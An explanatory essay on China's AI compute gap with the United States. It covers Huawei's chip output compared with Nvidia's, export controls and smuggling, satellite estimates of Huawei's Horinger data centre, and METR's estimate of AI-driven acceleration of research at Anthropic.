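In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines needed to make them. China's best hope of replacing the chips is Huawei, its leading AI chip designer. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these two gaps mean that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

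Huawei's Ascend 950 chip has half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia, because export controls stop it from buying the best lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. China probably won't have equivalent machines of its own until after 2030.

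Huawei is trying to work around this. It can make its chips bigger, which raises costs and produces more defects, or connect thousands of them into a single system. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't use that method until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to start. Somala and Bye therefore think Huawei will remain about four years behind for the rest of the decade.

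Memory is another bottleneck, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data fast enough. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's output was low partly because of a business decision. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC gave AI chips a fairly small share of its capacity because phone processors were more profitable. This was partly because so many of the large AI chips came out faulty, so the decision depended on how hard the chips were to make. Low yields had also held back Soviet chipmakers.

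Chinese customers wanted more AI chips than Huawei could make, so lack of demand does not explain the shortage. Huawei shipped 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, by SemiAnalysis's count. In September 2026 it put off selling them abroad because it could not meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank that wants to keep the export controls, gives a more extreme estimate of the gap. It writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's figures, since 100 times Huawei's 2026 output would be about four times Nvidia's. CFR's more useful estimate is that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China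 in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. How far behind China stays therefore depends heavily on American policy.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. They would have as much computing power as 200,000 Ascend 950s if they were all H100s, or 700,000 if they were all B300s, which is nearly half of Huawei's output for 2026. Smuggled chips could matter a great deal to a few Chinese developers, but $3 billion is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

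### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage at a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite photographs for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on and around each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fan blades showed which buildings were running. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

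The result was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2.

Horinger reached this size in August 2026, about two years after the largest site in the world, which had reached 80,000 H100-equivalents by August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at that pace, Horinger will then have about 3 per cent of the largest site's capacity.

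China may have bigger sites than Horinger. Cottier and Bye found two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Zhipu has built a much larger site using only Chinese chips, though the company had switched on only part of it by July. *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (TechNode, 2026) describes a project that would take about a tenth of Huawei's output for 2026.

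China's main constraint is chips, not buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, over 40 per cent of the American total. China has far less than 40 per cent of America's AI computing power because it lacks the chips to fill those buildings.

### What algorithms show and what chips show

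The gaps between models show that a company with good researchers and a reasonable amount of compute can copy algorithms fairly easily. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, although OpenAI published little about its methods. If China's models lag by seven months, most of that lag could be the time needed to test an idea and train a new model.

Chips look much more like jet engines. Four years after the export controls began, with strong government support and more demand than it could meet, Huawei still hadn't matched Nvidia's best chip of 2022. Its effort time for that chip is therefore more than four years, and longer if the effort began before the controls. Some of the delay comes from the embargo, since Huawei might have caught up sooner if SMIC could have bought the best lithography machines. But those machines are extremely hard to make, and the United States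 also depends on the Dutch company ASML for them.

Many Chinese developers have trained their models on Nvidia's chips, so the small gap between models does not show that China could keep up using only its own. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, searched developers' technical documents and found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. It found no information about chips for at least 40 per cent of the top models, so other laboratories may have used Ascend chips too. According to Epoch AI, the software for Chinese chips is less stable than Nvidia's and full of bugs, which gives developers another reason to prefer Nvidia's chips.

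Chinese developers are starting to use domestic chips for larger projects. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If a Chinese model trained entirely on such chips stayed within a few months of the American frontier, that would be much better evidence that China no longer needs foreign hardware.

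The shortage of chips may yet widen the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI thinks this gap has stayed fairly steady because the difference in compute has not grown much, and it doubts that China will narrow the gap in either models or compute in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu, has said the gap in AI may be widening.

### Whether AI research could lengthen leads

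AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, which could help a leader pull away. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying this. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

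The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

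A simple calculation shows how such an acceleration would affect a lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides have been improving at the same speed. A year later, the lead depends on who has sped up:

| Who doubles their speed | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level | How long the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | 6 months |
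| Only the leader | 9 months | 18 months |
| Both | 3 months | 3 months |

Raschka and Epoch AI measure the first, backward-looking kind of gap. If only the leader speeds up, that gap grows by just three months, while the time the follower needs to catch up triples. If both speed up, the measured gap halves even though the difference in ability is unchanged.

Open models were about three months behind closed ones in October 2025 and about three or four months behind in 2026, so the lag has barely changed. But if the leaders are now improving twice as fast, the same lag would mean roughly twice the difference in ability, or about 40 per cent more using METR's lower estimate. To stay only three months behind, the followers must also have sped up a great deal.

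Followers can use AI in their own research too, and open-weight models give them capable assistants only a few months after the leaders have them. They can also copy what the leader's AI discovers. Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

But AI systems that do research need chips, both to run and to carry out their experiments. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies can run more copies of better models than their competitors can. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain another advantage by training their models on user feedback. If AI comes to do most of the research, China's chip shortage could also slow its progress in algorithms, the area where it has kept up best so far.
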